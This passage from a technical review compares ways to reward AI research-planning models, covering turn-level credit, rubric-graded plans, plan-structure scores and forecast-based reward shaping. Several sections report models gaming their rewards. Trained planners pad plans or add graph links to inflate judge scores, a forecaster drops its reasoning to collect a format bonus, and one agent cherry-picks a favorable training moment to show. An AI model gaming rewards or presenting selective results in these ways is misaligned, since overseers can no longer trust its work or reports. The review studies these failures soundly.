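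For example, an attempt might have an advantage of 1.2 and two turns, a plan of 200 tokens and a routine progress check of 800. If the judge rates each token of the plan as four times as important as a token of the check, weights of 4 and 1 would give a weighted total of 4 × 200 + 1 × 800 = 1,600, but the attempt has only 1,000 tokens. Multiplying both weights by 1,000/1,600 gives 2.5 and 0.625, which keeps the size of the whole update the same. Each token of the plan then gets an advantage of 3.0 and each token of the check 0.75, instead of 1.2 for both.

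This method addresses the problem that a corrected typo earns as much credit as the decision to tune both optimizers. It only partly solves the problem that a good plan is penalized when a bug ruins the attempt. The weights can change the size of an advantage but not its sign. If an attempt scores below its group's average, a sound plan with a weight of 2.5 gets 2.5 times the usual penalty. To protect the plan, the judge would have to give it a low weight and give a high weight to the turn that caused the failure.

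Over roughly 578,000 turns, about 50 per attempt, the judge gave more credit to the early and middle parts of attempts than to the end, and more to turns in which Faraday delegated work to Codex. One would expect the important planning decisions to be in those turns. But these are the judge's estimates, and nobody tested them by changing a highly weighted turn and running the attempt again.

To see whether the weights mattered, Falck and colleagues continued training a late version of Faraday with uniform credit. The average reward collapsed after about 50 updates, while it kept rising in the run with turn-level credit. Turn-level credit therefore seems to have prevented a breakdown late in training. The collapse isn't strong evidence that uniform credit can't train a research planner, because Faraday had used uniform credit for its first 489 updates, which were most of its training.

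The cause of the collapse is also unclear. Before it happened, the version of the model that generated attempts and the version that learned from them assigned increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens. This instability is common in this kind of training and doesn't necessarily mean that the planner had learned the wrong things about planning.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the same base model to write all the code itself. They used the settings from Faraday's final training stage but allowed an hour per attempt instead of Faraday's 30 minutes. The model still scored lower than Faraday after the same number of updates, and its training collapsed after about 300 updates, so those settings don't guarantee stable training. The lower scores suggest that the small model was more useful directing a strong coding agent than working alone, which is unsurprising because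 the worker is much larger.

### Did Faraday beat the agents it competed with?

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with two frontier agents working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent attempted every task eight times, and Faraday had the highest average score on 73% of the machine learning tasks and 60% of the held-out science tasks. If all three agents were equally good, each would come first on about a third of the tasks.

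The 60% is more meaningful than the 73%, because Faraday was trained on the tasks that produced the 73%. On the held-out tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. These gains are modest, but they are in scientific fields that Faraday wasn't trained on.

Some of the differences are the kind a planner should make. One task required training a neural network to produce precisely timed signals. When training first failed, Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a training method that worked. GPT-5.5 alone pushed its network toward the desired behavior with special starting values and extra training objectives, then selected a favorable moment in training to show. In another task, Faraday repeated each measurement five times and reported the spread, while GPT-5.5's best attempt used a single run.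 A planner with these habits would be more likely to choose plan A. The researchers picked such examples from the cases where Faraday's lead was largest, so they don't show what it usually does.

The researchers also tested whether better instructions could achieve the same thing without training. They had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite the prompt for GPT-5.5 over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback on earlier attempts. The final prompt included warnings against many specific mistakes, such as stopping early or adjusting a simulation until it matched the paper, but it barely improved the score.

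This makes it less likely that Faraday's advantage comes from a few tips that anyone could write down. But the search for a better prompt used only 1,920 attempts, compared with Faraday's 53,000, and it optimized the prompt for GPT-5.5 working alone. A fairer comparison would put GPT-5.5 or Claude in Faraday's role, with the same instructions and its own Codex to direct. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of Faraday's lead over the frontier agents comes from using two models, one to keep track of the research and one to write the code.

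The comparison with the untrained model doesn't have this problem. Both versions directed the same worker, so the difference must come from the planner. But Faraday may write better first plans, give clearer briefs, notice more mistakes or produce better write-ups, and the judge rewards all of these. Since Zhu and colleagues found that outcome training mostly improved recovery from mistakes, it would be useful to know how much of Faraday's gain came from better first plans.

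### Do experts agree with the judge?

Faraday was trained throughout to score well with this kind of judge and its two rivals weren't, so the scores could overstate its lead. GPT-5.5 served as the judge, as Faraday's worker and as one of the rivals, so the judge may have favored code written in its own style. That could have lowered Claude's scores, but it wouldn't explain Faraday's lead over GPT-5.5.

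To check the judge, Falck and colleagues asked researchers who had or were pursuing PhDs to rank six attempts at the same figure. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 on average if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of pairs ranked in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Who is compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
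|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and experts | 0.19 | about 60% |
| Simpler judge and experts | 0.15 | about 58% |
| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and itself | 0.66 | 83% |

The judge agrees with experts only slightly more often than a coin toss would, but experts don't agree with each other much more often than that. Agreement may be higher on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose ten tasks on which the two automated judges disagreed strongly. Even so, the test gives little support for the rubrics. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be chance.

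A judge that is consistent but often wrong can be a dangerous source of reward. If it regularly gives higher scores for something irrelevant, such as a longer write-up, each update would push the planner further toward producing it. The rubric judge's low noise therefore helps only to the extent that the judge measures the right thing.

In a second study, experts ranked one attempt each by Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5 without knowing which was which. Faraday came first in 29 of 41 rankings, compared with about 14 expected by chance. This is good evidence that Faraday hadn't simply learned to fool the judge. But the researchers used only cases in which the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead of both rivals. The study therefore shows that experts usually agree with the judge when it scores Faraday well ahead, but not that they would prefer Faraday's work on a typical task.

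For four of the replicated papers, the original researchers also commented on Faraday's work. Some comments were about its choice of a smaller experiment, one of the main planning decisions in these tasks. One researcher praised a "nice and clever toy task design", while another comment was that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

### How much of the planning the paper had already done

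A paper gives Faraday a research question, a method and a claim to test. If the task were to replicate a figure from the optimizer study by Wen and colleagues, the paper would already explain that both optimizers need careful tuning and that the comparison should cover several model sizes. Faraday would have to fit the work into an hour, but it wouldn't have to discover that plan A is better than plan B. A lab with a new question has no such paper, and its judge has no original figure to compare with the result.

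The papers are also well known, so the models' training data probably covered many of them. All the agents did worse on more recent papers. Falck and colleagues suggest this is because the training data covers these papers less and the papers' experiments are harder to scale down.

The researchers tried to make the tasks less familiar by having Claude Opus 4.8 write 20 altered versions. Some changed the dataset but kept the paper's claim, while others kept the setting and changed the claim, often to its opposite. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20, so its lead probably doesn't depend on remembering published results. However, the altered papers still supplied a goal and a method, and no experts checked the judge's scores on them.

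Another test gave Faraday more time, using eight new figures that the researchers expected could be replicated at full scale within eight hours on up to eight B300 GPUs. Faraday beat Claude on five of the eight and had the higher average score. With one attempt per task, this is too little evidence to show that Faraday is better at longer projects, because if the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still win five or more tasks about 36% of the time. The result does show that a planner trained on attempts of up to an hour can remain competitive over several hours. As in the shorter tests, the judge's scores determined who won, and nobody compared those scores with experts' scores at this scale.

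### Does a planner suit workers it hasn't trained with?

A planner trained with frozen workers may adapt to those workers' weaknesses, which is a problem because labs replace their models every few months. For example, if the workers are unreliable, the planner might learn to choose short plans such as plan B and keep choosing them after the lab replaces the workers with better ones.

Falck and colleagues took a version of Faraday that had trained only with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as its worker and replaced that worker with GPT-5.5. The average score on the held-out tasks rose, so the planner could use a better worker without more training. A lab can therefore train with a cheap worker and switch to an expensive one later. But a stronger worker would probably raise the score of almost any planner. The researchers didn't make the same switch with the untrained planner, so the test doesn't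 show whether Faraday's training still helped as much after the switch.

*ToolOrchestra* includes that missing comparison. Su and colleagues tested their planner before and after training, both with models that were available during training and with a new set of models:

| Benchmark | Familiar workers: untrained → trained | New workers: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 30.6 → 37.1 | 12.6 → 22.0 |
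| FRAMES (questions that need several sources) | 68.9 → 76.3 | 34.9 → 73.8 |
| τ²-Bench (using tools to serve customers) | 72.3 → 80.2 | 38.3 → 48.8 |

All the scores were lower with the new workers, which didn't include GPT-5, but the benefit of training was larger on every benchmark. The planner had therefore learned something more general than the behavior of particular models. The cost saving carried over less well. With the new workers, training reduced the average cost per question only from 37.9 to 34.8 cents.

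Unlike Faraday, this planner had the advantage of training with a different selection of tools and workers, and different prices, for each task. It could also read a description of each worker's strengths. Results from the Conductor also suggest that such variety is useful. At first, the Conductor always had the same seven workers to choose from and rarely used the weaker ones. After a short period of extra training with random selections of workers, it worked well with only the open models and did as well as before with the strongest ones.

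The workers can vary in this way and still be frozen, because each worker's weights stay the same throughout. Comparing the plans within a GRPO group remains fair as long as every attempt has the same workers available.

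## Rewarding a plan by grading it against a rubric

Faraday's judge graded finished attempts, but a judge can also grade a plan as soon as the planner has written it. The score then arrives within minutes, and a worker's bug can't affect it because no worker has started. This removes most of the delay and luck from the feedback, but the feedback is only useful if plans with good grades also work when someone carries them out.

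Researchers usually give the judge a rubric instead of asking for one overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues) reports that in medicine and science, rubrics written for each question produced better models than overall ratings did. The improvement was up to 31% on a benchmark of health conversations.

### Turning papers into exercises

The main test of this idea for research plans is by Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. They compare it to an apprenticeship, in which a supervisor criticizes a student's plan before the student runs any experiments. Supervisors can't comment on thousands of plans, so the researchers got the criticism from published papers:

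1. A language model reads a paper and writes a research goal, which describes the problem that the paper solved but leaves out the solution. It also writes 15 rubric items that a good plan should satisfy, and a reference solution.
2. A second model cuts the 15 items to ten and keeps the best of up to three goals per paper.
3. The planner sees only the goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
4. The judge sees the plan, the rubric and the reference solution, and scores the plan.

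The judge was a frozen copy of the planner, Qwen3-30B, from before training. It could grade the planner's work because only the judge had the rubric, and checking whether a plan includes a certain control experiment is much easier than thinking of the experiment.

For each item, the judge also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting effort. The item counts only if the judge finds no violation. The reward is

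$$r = \frac{\text{items satisfied}}{\text{items in the rubric}} - \text{penalty}$$

where the penalty is 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies six of ten items gets 0.6, or −0.4 if it exceeds 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans became much longer in early experiments. A longer plan has more chances to mention something in the rubric.

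GRPO then compared eight plans for the same goal. The machine learning version used 6,872 goals, one per paper, and needed only 100 updates.

### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts looked at each pair, which took 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan in 31 cases and the untrained model's in 2. The average grade rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10, where 8 means that a student could mostly follow the plan. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. The ICML 2026 version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds a comparison with Grok 4, a much larger model, in which experts preferred the trained model's plans for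 59.6% of goals.

The gains were uneven:

| Which plan is better at this? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Leading to good research outcomes, in the expert's estimate | 73.4% |
| Testing the hypotheses soundly | 72.5% |
| Making clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Avoiding unnecessary steps and complexity | 36.4% |

The last two rows matter a lot for decomposition, because workers need clear briefs and a planner has to decide which steps are worth the resources they take. Training improved the scientific content of the plans but made them somewhat harder to carry out.

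The researchers also trained separate models on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight quantitative fields. Since they couldn't afford experts for these, they had three frontier models grade the plans. The paper's abstract reports relative gains of 12–22%, while its results section reports 10–15%. The absolute gains are small. On the preprints, the share of rubric items satisfied rose from about 27% to a little over 30%.

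The training carried over between fields. The medical model improved by 15% on machine learning goals and by 17.5% on the preprints, where it beat the model trained on preprints. It must have learned something general, which could be a real planning skill, such as including control experiments, or a way of writing that judges like. We can't tell which from the experts' preferences, because they saw only plans from the machine learning model on machine learning goals.

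### When the judge becomes too generous

The frozen judge's scores kept rising as training continued, but those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model grading with the same rubrics, stopped improving after about 120 updates. The later plans contained more superfluous details, which may have inflated the frozen judge's scores. The frozen judge also rated the plans as more economical over time, while Claude rated them as less so. The experts' low marks for feasibility support Claude's ratings.

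Goel and colleagues avoided the worst of this by using the model from update 100. To know when to stop, they needed a judge better than the one used in training. A lab training the world's best model doesn't have one, and the researchers say it would have to use human experts instead.

Claude wasn't a very good judge either, agreeing with the majority of experts about which of two plans was better overall only 50% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-5. It chose the trained model's plan in fewer than 30% of comparisons for medicine and for the preprints, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually chose it. So the evidence that training improves plans outside machine learning depends on which judge one trusts.

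A judge can be wrong about whether a plan satisfies the rubric, or the rubric can leave out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) separated these problems by training models to answer medical and science questions. Of the rubric items newly credited by a weak judge, the share that three frontier models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during the medical training. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one.

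The same study tested Qwen3-30B as a judge, and it gave undeserved credit on 31–37% of all items. Goel and colleagues had also found models of this size too lenient, so they made their judge list a plan's weaknesses before grading it.

Using a better judge didn't fix the problems with the rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the original model's answers for 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including things that a good answer should contain, which are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer could go wrong.

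The general guidelines that Goel and colleagues used partly remedy this, since a plan is supposed to earn nothing for an item it treats vaguely or wastefully. In tests with a smaller planner, plans satisfied 29.7% of the items after training with both the guidelines and the specific items, and about 20% after training with either one alone. But the guideline on cost didn't work because the judge couldn't apply it well.

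### Rubric items that the question gives away

One research goal in that dataset is to develop a fully automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The first item in its rubric requires the method to be fully automated. A planner could try to earn this point by restating the goal.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this criterion leakage and measures it by asking a language model which rubric items it could infer from each question alone. The model judged that it could infer 31% of the items for the machine learning goals of Goel and colleagues, 34% for their preprint goals, and between 11.9% and 19.2% for three other datasets. Leakage happens because the question and the rubric come from the same parts of a paper.

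Leaked rubric items still have some value, because a plan should meet the stated requirements. GRPO also limits the damage, because once all eight plans in a group satisfy a leaked item, it adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the comparison. But until then, the planner earns reward for paraphrasing the requirements, and if three of ten items leak, only seven are left to distinguish good plans from bad ones.

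*PaperGym* therefore takes the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. A model writes one set of rubric items from the question alone and another from the question and the reference answer. It then merges the two sets and keeps the ten most important items. This reduced leakage to 3.7%.

Wang and colleagues use each rubric twice in training. First, the planner writes a plan, and a copy of the same model that is given the rubric computes its own probability for each token. Training moves the planner's probabilities toward the copy's, so the planner gets feedback on every token instead of one score per plan. The second stage is GRPO, with the rubric score as the reward. For three small models, the two stages together raised the average score on five benchmarks by 4.8 to 5.6 points, compared with 0.3 to 2.1 points for GRPO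 alone.

The researchers also compared their data with RubricHub Science, an existing set of questions and rubrics. Language models judged plans from three versions of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and picked the best:

| Version | Picked as best |
|---|---|
| Trained on *PaperGym* data | 58.1% |
| Trained on RubricHub Science | 28.2% |
| Untrained | 13.7% |

This comparison is weaker evidence about rubric rewards than it seems, because both trained versions went through only the first stage and never received a rubric score as a reward. The datasets also differ in ways other than leakage. The comparison supports *PaperGym* as teaching material, but it doesn't show that less leakage makes a better reward.

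The effect of adding the reward was mixed. The model beat the untrained one in 73.6% of comparisons after the first stage, but in 68.2% after GRPO. Its win rate for novelty rose from 63% to 80%, but fell from 72% to 62% for scientific soundness and from 72% to 66% for execution quality. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward hacking, since the model wrote longer plans to match more rubric items. They also note that most items reward an innovative method. Only 36% concern the experiments, so the reward trains the model to invent a method more than to organize the work.

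### Grading the structure of a plan

Hussain and colleagues also reward the planner for how the parts of its plan fit together. Their system, DecomposeR, answers questions by searching the web, and its plans are graphs with three types of node. A search node contains a query, an aggregate node combines its inputs into a short report, and one answer node writes the final text. A small graph for the question "How much faster than AdamW are newer optimizers?" might look like this:

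| Node | Type | Task | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Search | How carefully published comparisons tuned AdamW | None |
| S2 | Search | Speedups of new optimizers at several model sizes | None |
| S3 | Search | Optimizer rankings late in training | None |
| A1 | Aggregate | How much of the speedup survives equal tuning | S1, S2 |
| A2 | Aggregate | How the speedup changes with size and training length | S2, S3 |
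| Answer | Answer | The overall speedup and its limits | A1, A2 |

The planner first writes a graph, sees the search results, and revises the graph once. An invalid graph earns 0, and a valid one earns

$$R = 0.4\,C + 0.3\,Q + 0.3\,E$$

where $C$ measures how closely the nodes match a rubric, $Q$ whether the queries are relevant and different from each other, and $E$ the structure of the graph. As in training with frozen workers, the update covers only the planner's own tokens. A separately trained answerer writes the reports and the final answer later, so its mistakes can't affect the planner's reward.

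The structure score is

$$E = 0.4\,B + 0.4\,I + 0.2\,S$$

In the example, $S$ is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 because there are three searches. $I$ is the average of the share of searches that feed at least two reports (one of three) and the share of reports that have at least two inputs (both), which gives 0.67. $B$ is (1 − 1/2), because there are two reports, multiplied by how different the reports are. If that difference is 0.6, $B$ is 0.3 and $E$ is 0.52.

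The planner can raise this score without improving the plan. If it adds two arrows, from S1 to A2 and from S3 to A1, every search feeds both reports. $I$ becomes 1 and $E$ rises to 0.65, even if the extra inputs are irrelevant. During training, the number of arrows did grow faster than the number of nodes. Hussain and colleagues interpret this as better reuse of evidence, but adding arrows just to raise the score would produce the same pattern. Moonshot phased out its reward for delegating, but this reward stays throughout training, so it could change what the planner learns to do.

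Fortunately, the researchers also checked whether the plans led to better answers. They gave plans from four planners to the same model, GPT-4.1, which carried them out:

| Planner | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to imitate example plans | 35.4 | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Then rewarded for the final answer | 37.5 | 37.3 | 65.5 |
| Then rewarded for the plan | 39.8 | 39.7 | 69.4 |
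| GPT-5 with a planning prompt | 39.5 | 40.3 | 68.5 |

This is the best evidence that rewarding plans before their results are known can work. Grading the plan improved the answers about twice as much as grading the final answer, or more, and brought a planner with 8 billion parameters level with GPT-5. The comparison may understate what outcome rewards can do, though, because the planner and the answerer learned at the same time in the run that rewarded the final answer. A planner trained on outcomes with a frozen answerer might have done better.

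The full system, including the trained answerer, scored 5.1 to 8.0 points higher than WebExplorer-8B, an open search agent of the same size. But the tasks are all questions about existing literature and web pages. An unnecessary search does little harm, and no node in the graph runs an experiment.

The rubric score $C$ would also need to change for experimental plans. It compares the plan's wording with the rubric's, and Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that this can give too much credit to similar but incomplete content. "Tune the new optimizer" is close in wording to "tune both optimizers", so plan B might score almost the same as plan A.

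### Plans that look better than they turn out

A plan can satisfy every item in a rubric and still fail. Reviewers may find a proposal convincing because they can't see what will go wrong, and training on their grades would produce more such proposals.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how wrong such judgments can be. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers a proposal about language models. Human experts had written 19 of these, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their projects and wrote short papers. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Reviewers had already graded the proposals on paper, and 58 other reviewers then graded the completed projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

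| Average grade (1–10) | AI proposals: before → after | Human proposals: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.4 → 3.4 | 4.6 → 4.0 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 → 4.1 | 4.8 → 4.8 |
| Excitement | 5.7 → 3.9 | 4.4 → 4.5 |

Before execution, the AI's proposals scored significantly higher than the human ones. After execution, they scored lower, though this difference could be due to chance. The grades before and after execution were only weakly correlated, and the correlation was negative for the excitement grades of AI proposals.

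The reviewers' comments explain part of the drop. Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. They rarely noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics or high computing costs, which became obvious once the experiments had been run. Changes to the proposals weren't the main cause. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving these projects out didn't change the conclusions.

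This is a serious warning about using such grades as a reward, although it applies less directly to decomposition. Most of the grade depended on whether the proposed method was any good, but a planner succeeds when a sound plan for testing a bad method shows that it is bad. All of the proposals were also about prompting techniques, and the AI that wrote them is now old.

The reviewers also had no rubric written for the particular proposal. A missing baseline is the kind of flaw a rubric item can cover, and a judge with that item could have caught it from the plan alone, though many of these experts missed it.

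A little evidence suggests that experts' ratings of written plans can predict results. In *HARPA* (2025), experts rated the HARPA system's research proposals as more feasible than a baseline's, and an AI agent carried them out successfully nearly twice as often. But this compares two systems, so it doesn't show that experts can tell which of two plans from the same planner will work better.

In *IdeaScientist* (2026), the grades two experts gave the same proposals had a correlation of 0.56, and the best AI judges agreed with the experts' average about as well. An AI judge may therefore be nearly as good as an expert at grading proposals. But this agreement doesn't show that the judge's grades predict how projects will turn out, because experts may not be able to predict that either.

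### Would a rubric catch plan B?

For the optimizer question, a rubric with five items could look like this:

| Rubric item | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Trains models with both the old and the new optimizer | Yes | Yes |
| Tunes the new optimizer | Yes | Yes |
| Says whether the lab should switch | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the old optimizer as many tuning runs as the new one | Yes | No |
| Compares them at three or more model sizes | Yes | No |
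| **Reward** | **1.0** | **0.6** |

Suppose one of four attempts follows plan A and three follow plan B. The plan A attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each plan B attempt gets −0.58. These are the same advantages as when the lab knew the right answer from an earlier large run, so the planner learns the same thing without anyone training a model.

The item on equal tuning exposes the main flaw in plan B, and the item on model sizes exposes its reliance on a single comparison. The other three items follow almost directly from the question, so a rubric made only of such items would give both plans full marks. The advantage of taking rubrics from the methods of real papers is that they can supply items like the two useful ones here, which could come from the study by Wen and colleagues.

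Keeping each requirement in a separate item also makes a judge less likely to give credit for partial work. If a single item said "tunes both optimizers and compares them at several sizes", a lenient judge might give plan B credit for doing half of the tuning.

Even this rubric rewards naming the steps more than choosing their size well. A plan could include equal tuning and three model sizes, but allow only two tuning runs per optimizer and use models too small for the lab to learn anything from. It would satisfy all five items and be nearly useless. A fixed minimum, such as 20 tuning runs, would be wasteful for some projects and too low for others.

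The rubric would also reject some good plans. Suppose the lab has already tuned AdamW thoroughly at every relevant model size. It should reuse those results and spend its tuning runs on the new optimizer, but its plan would then fail the item on equal tuning, just like plan B. The documentation goal has the same problem. One of its items requires trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, because the original paper used that method. A planner with a different good method would lose the point.

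Rubric items that state a purpose can help with both problems. A plan could satisfy "Shows that the old optimizer's settings are close to the best available" with last year's results, but not with two cursory tuning runs. The judge then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, which is much harder than counting runs, so this only works with a strong judge. Rubrics based on several papers about the same question would also be less likely to require one paper's method.

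Other remedies make a rubric harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some items at each training step, so the planner can't optimize for one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* updated DR Tulu's rubrics using new search results and differences between the model's current answers. If the planner started writing plans that promised equal tuning with only two runs, a new item could penalize that.

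A person or model still has to recognize a plan's flaws from its text. This is realistic for flaws like untuned baselines, which researchers have known about for years. It is much harder when the plan depends on a fact nobody knows yet, such as whether a speedup on small models will hold at full size.

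## Rewarding a plan by its predicted results

A rubric lists what a good plan should contain, but a lab wants to know whether the plan will work. Some researchers therefore use a model to predict the results of research before anyone runs it. A planner could receive this prediction as a reward minutes after writing its plan. The predictions would have to be accurate enough to use as a reward, and stay accurate as the planner learns which plans score well.

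### Adding a forecast without changing the goal

The simplest method is to add the forecast to the outcome reward, but this can teach the planner to prefer worse plans. Say plan X has a forecast of 0.9 but succeeds 30% of the time, while plan Y has a forecast of 0.5 and succeeds 50% of the time. If the forecast has weight $w$, the average rewards are

$$X: 0.3 + 0.9w \qquad Y: 0.5 + 0.5w$$

and X earns more whenever $w$ is above 0.5. In a well-known case of this problem, an agent that was supposed to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles instead, because it collected an extra reward on every lap.

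Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of extra reward that avoids this, called potential-based shaping. It starts from a potential $\Phi(s)$, which can be any score for the state $s$ of the project, such as the forecast chance of success. A step that takes the project from state $s$ to state $s'$ earns

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

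where $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count less. With $\gamma = 1$, a failed attempt at the optimizer question might look like this:

| Step | Forecast afterwards | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| The lab asks the question | 0.4 | |
| The planner writes plan A | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| A worker's bug spoils a comparison | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| The project ends with a wrong answer | 0 | −0.3 |
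| **Total** | | **−0.4** |

The last forecast is defined as zero, which *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives as the only requirement on the potential when attempts have a finite length. Every forecast along the way is then added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and only the starting forecast remains. Every attempt at the same question therefore gets −0.4 in total, whatever its plan. Plan X averages 0.3 − 0.4 and plan Y averages 0.5 − 0.4, so Y stays ahead even though the forecasts favored X.

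*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the environment, no other extra reward for moving between states is guaranteed to preserve the best strategy. The guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training, so a lab can keep improving its forecaster. But it doesn't cover an agent that earns the extra reward for its own predictions, so the planner shouldn't write its own forecast.

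### Why the forecast has to reach individual steps

If GRPO gives one score to each whole attempt, potential-based shaping has no effect. In the group of four attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, shaping would lower every reward by 0.4, to 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, and the advantages would stay at 1.73 for the first attempt and −0.58 for the others. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward change is potential-based shaping if and only if it shifts every attempt from the same start by the same amount. An extra reward that changes how GRPO compares whole attempts is therefore not potential-based shaping and loses its guarantee.

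The forecast can help if each step gets credit for the change in the forecast it caused. In the table, plan A would get +0.3 although the project failed, and the bug would get −0.4. Outcome rewards don't separate the plan from its execution in this way. This method doesn't work with the stepwise version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, which would give the plan the whole −0.4.

However, crediting the plan only with the immediate change in the forecast also removes the later corrections that made wrong forecasts harmless. Methods that protect plans more from bad luck therefore depend more on the forecaster being right. From a starting forecast of 0.4, plan X would get +0.5 and plan Y only +0.1, so the planner would learn to write plan X.

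The lab can reduce this dependence by correcting the forecaster with real outcomes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related result by Wiewiora. For simple learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then improves.

A lab could also estimate a state's value without a forecaster, by continuing from that state several times and counting the successes. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this on math problems. They cut each solution at five points, had the model continue four times from each, and credited each segment with the change in the success rate. After the same number of updates, this method was 1.5 percentage points ahead of ordinary GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of the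 tokens, so with the same number of tokens the method made 50 updates instead of 584 and finished 14.3 points behind. Using four continuations to estimate the value of a research plan would require carrying out the project four more times.

Small extra rewards can cause another problem in GRPO. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents in environments that included a text game about household tasks. In that game, an agent earned 10 points for success and at most 0.1 points in total for improving its predictions of what it would see next. All eleven runs that kept both this bonus and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. In the household game, the agents' predictions became almost perfect, but their success rate fell to about zero.

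Making the bonus ten times smaller didn't help, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards magnifies even tiny differences when every attempt in the group fails. Training without this division did about as well as training without the bonus. Early attempts at research projects would mostly fail too, so a lab that adds forecasts to GRPO should probably leave out the division.

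### Can a model tell which idea will work?

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses 11,488 pairs of ideas built from public leaderboards, mostly for language tasks. Given a research goal and descriptions of two methods without their results, the model has to predict which method scored higher. It gets each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

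| Model | Main test | Other fields, 2024 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the right answers | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 71.4% | 48.4% |

A small model can therefore learn to forecast research results, but most of its lead over GPT-5 disappears in other fields. Its advantage on the main test may partly come from preferring newer methods. The model trained on the right answers scored 84.9% when the newer idea had won and 69.7% when the older one had. Mule and colleagues also tested the forecasts on later work, using 52 pairs in which every paper dated from 2025 or later. The model that reasoned before answering got 57.7% right and GPT-5 got 48.1%, a difference of only five pairs.

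The researchers also encountered reward hacking. They rewarded correct answers and gave a small bonus for following a format that had a place for reasoning before the answer. In one run, the model eventually stopped reasoning and wrote only the nine tokens it needed for the reward. When the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences. Another version called an idea better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions had no dates. Starting with a few example explanations from papers kept the reasoning coherent in some versions. The version that had stopped reasoning still scored 72.7%, so the hacking didn't ruin the forecasts. But it would make it harder for a lab to find out why a forecaster rates a certain plan highly.

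Leaderboards also leave out most failures, so a forecaster trained on them mostly learns to distinguish good methods from better ones. Early in training, a planner will write many plans that fail completely, and the forecaster's training data will include few examples of such failures.

A lab's own records don't have this gap. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, including changes that made things worse. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from each new change, and measured the correlation between its ranking and the real one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Across five research settings, the average correlation rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with records from the same setting in the prompt. In a second test, records from other settings raised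 it from 0.63 to 0.73.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared 13 language models in one setting, and the worst model with records ranked changes slightly better than the best model without them. But records from other settings can also mislead. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help in a setting that already used Muon, because such variants had mostly helped in other settings. The variant made the model worse, as Opus had predicted without any records.

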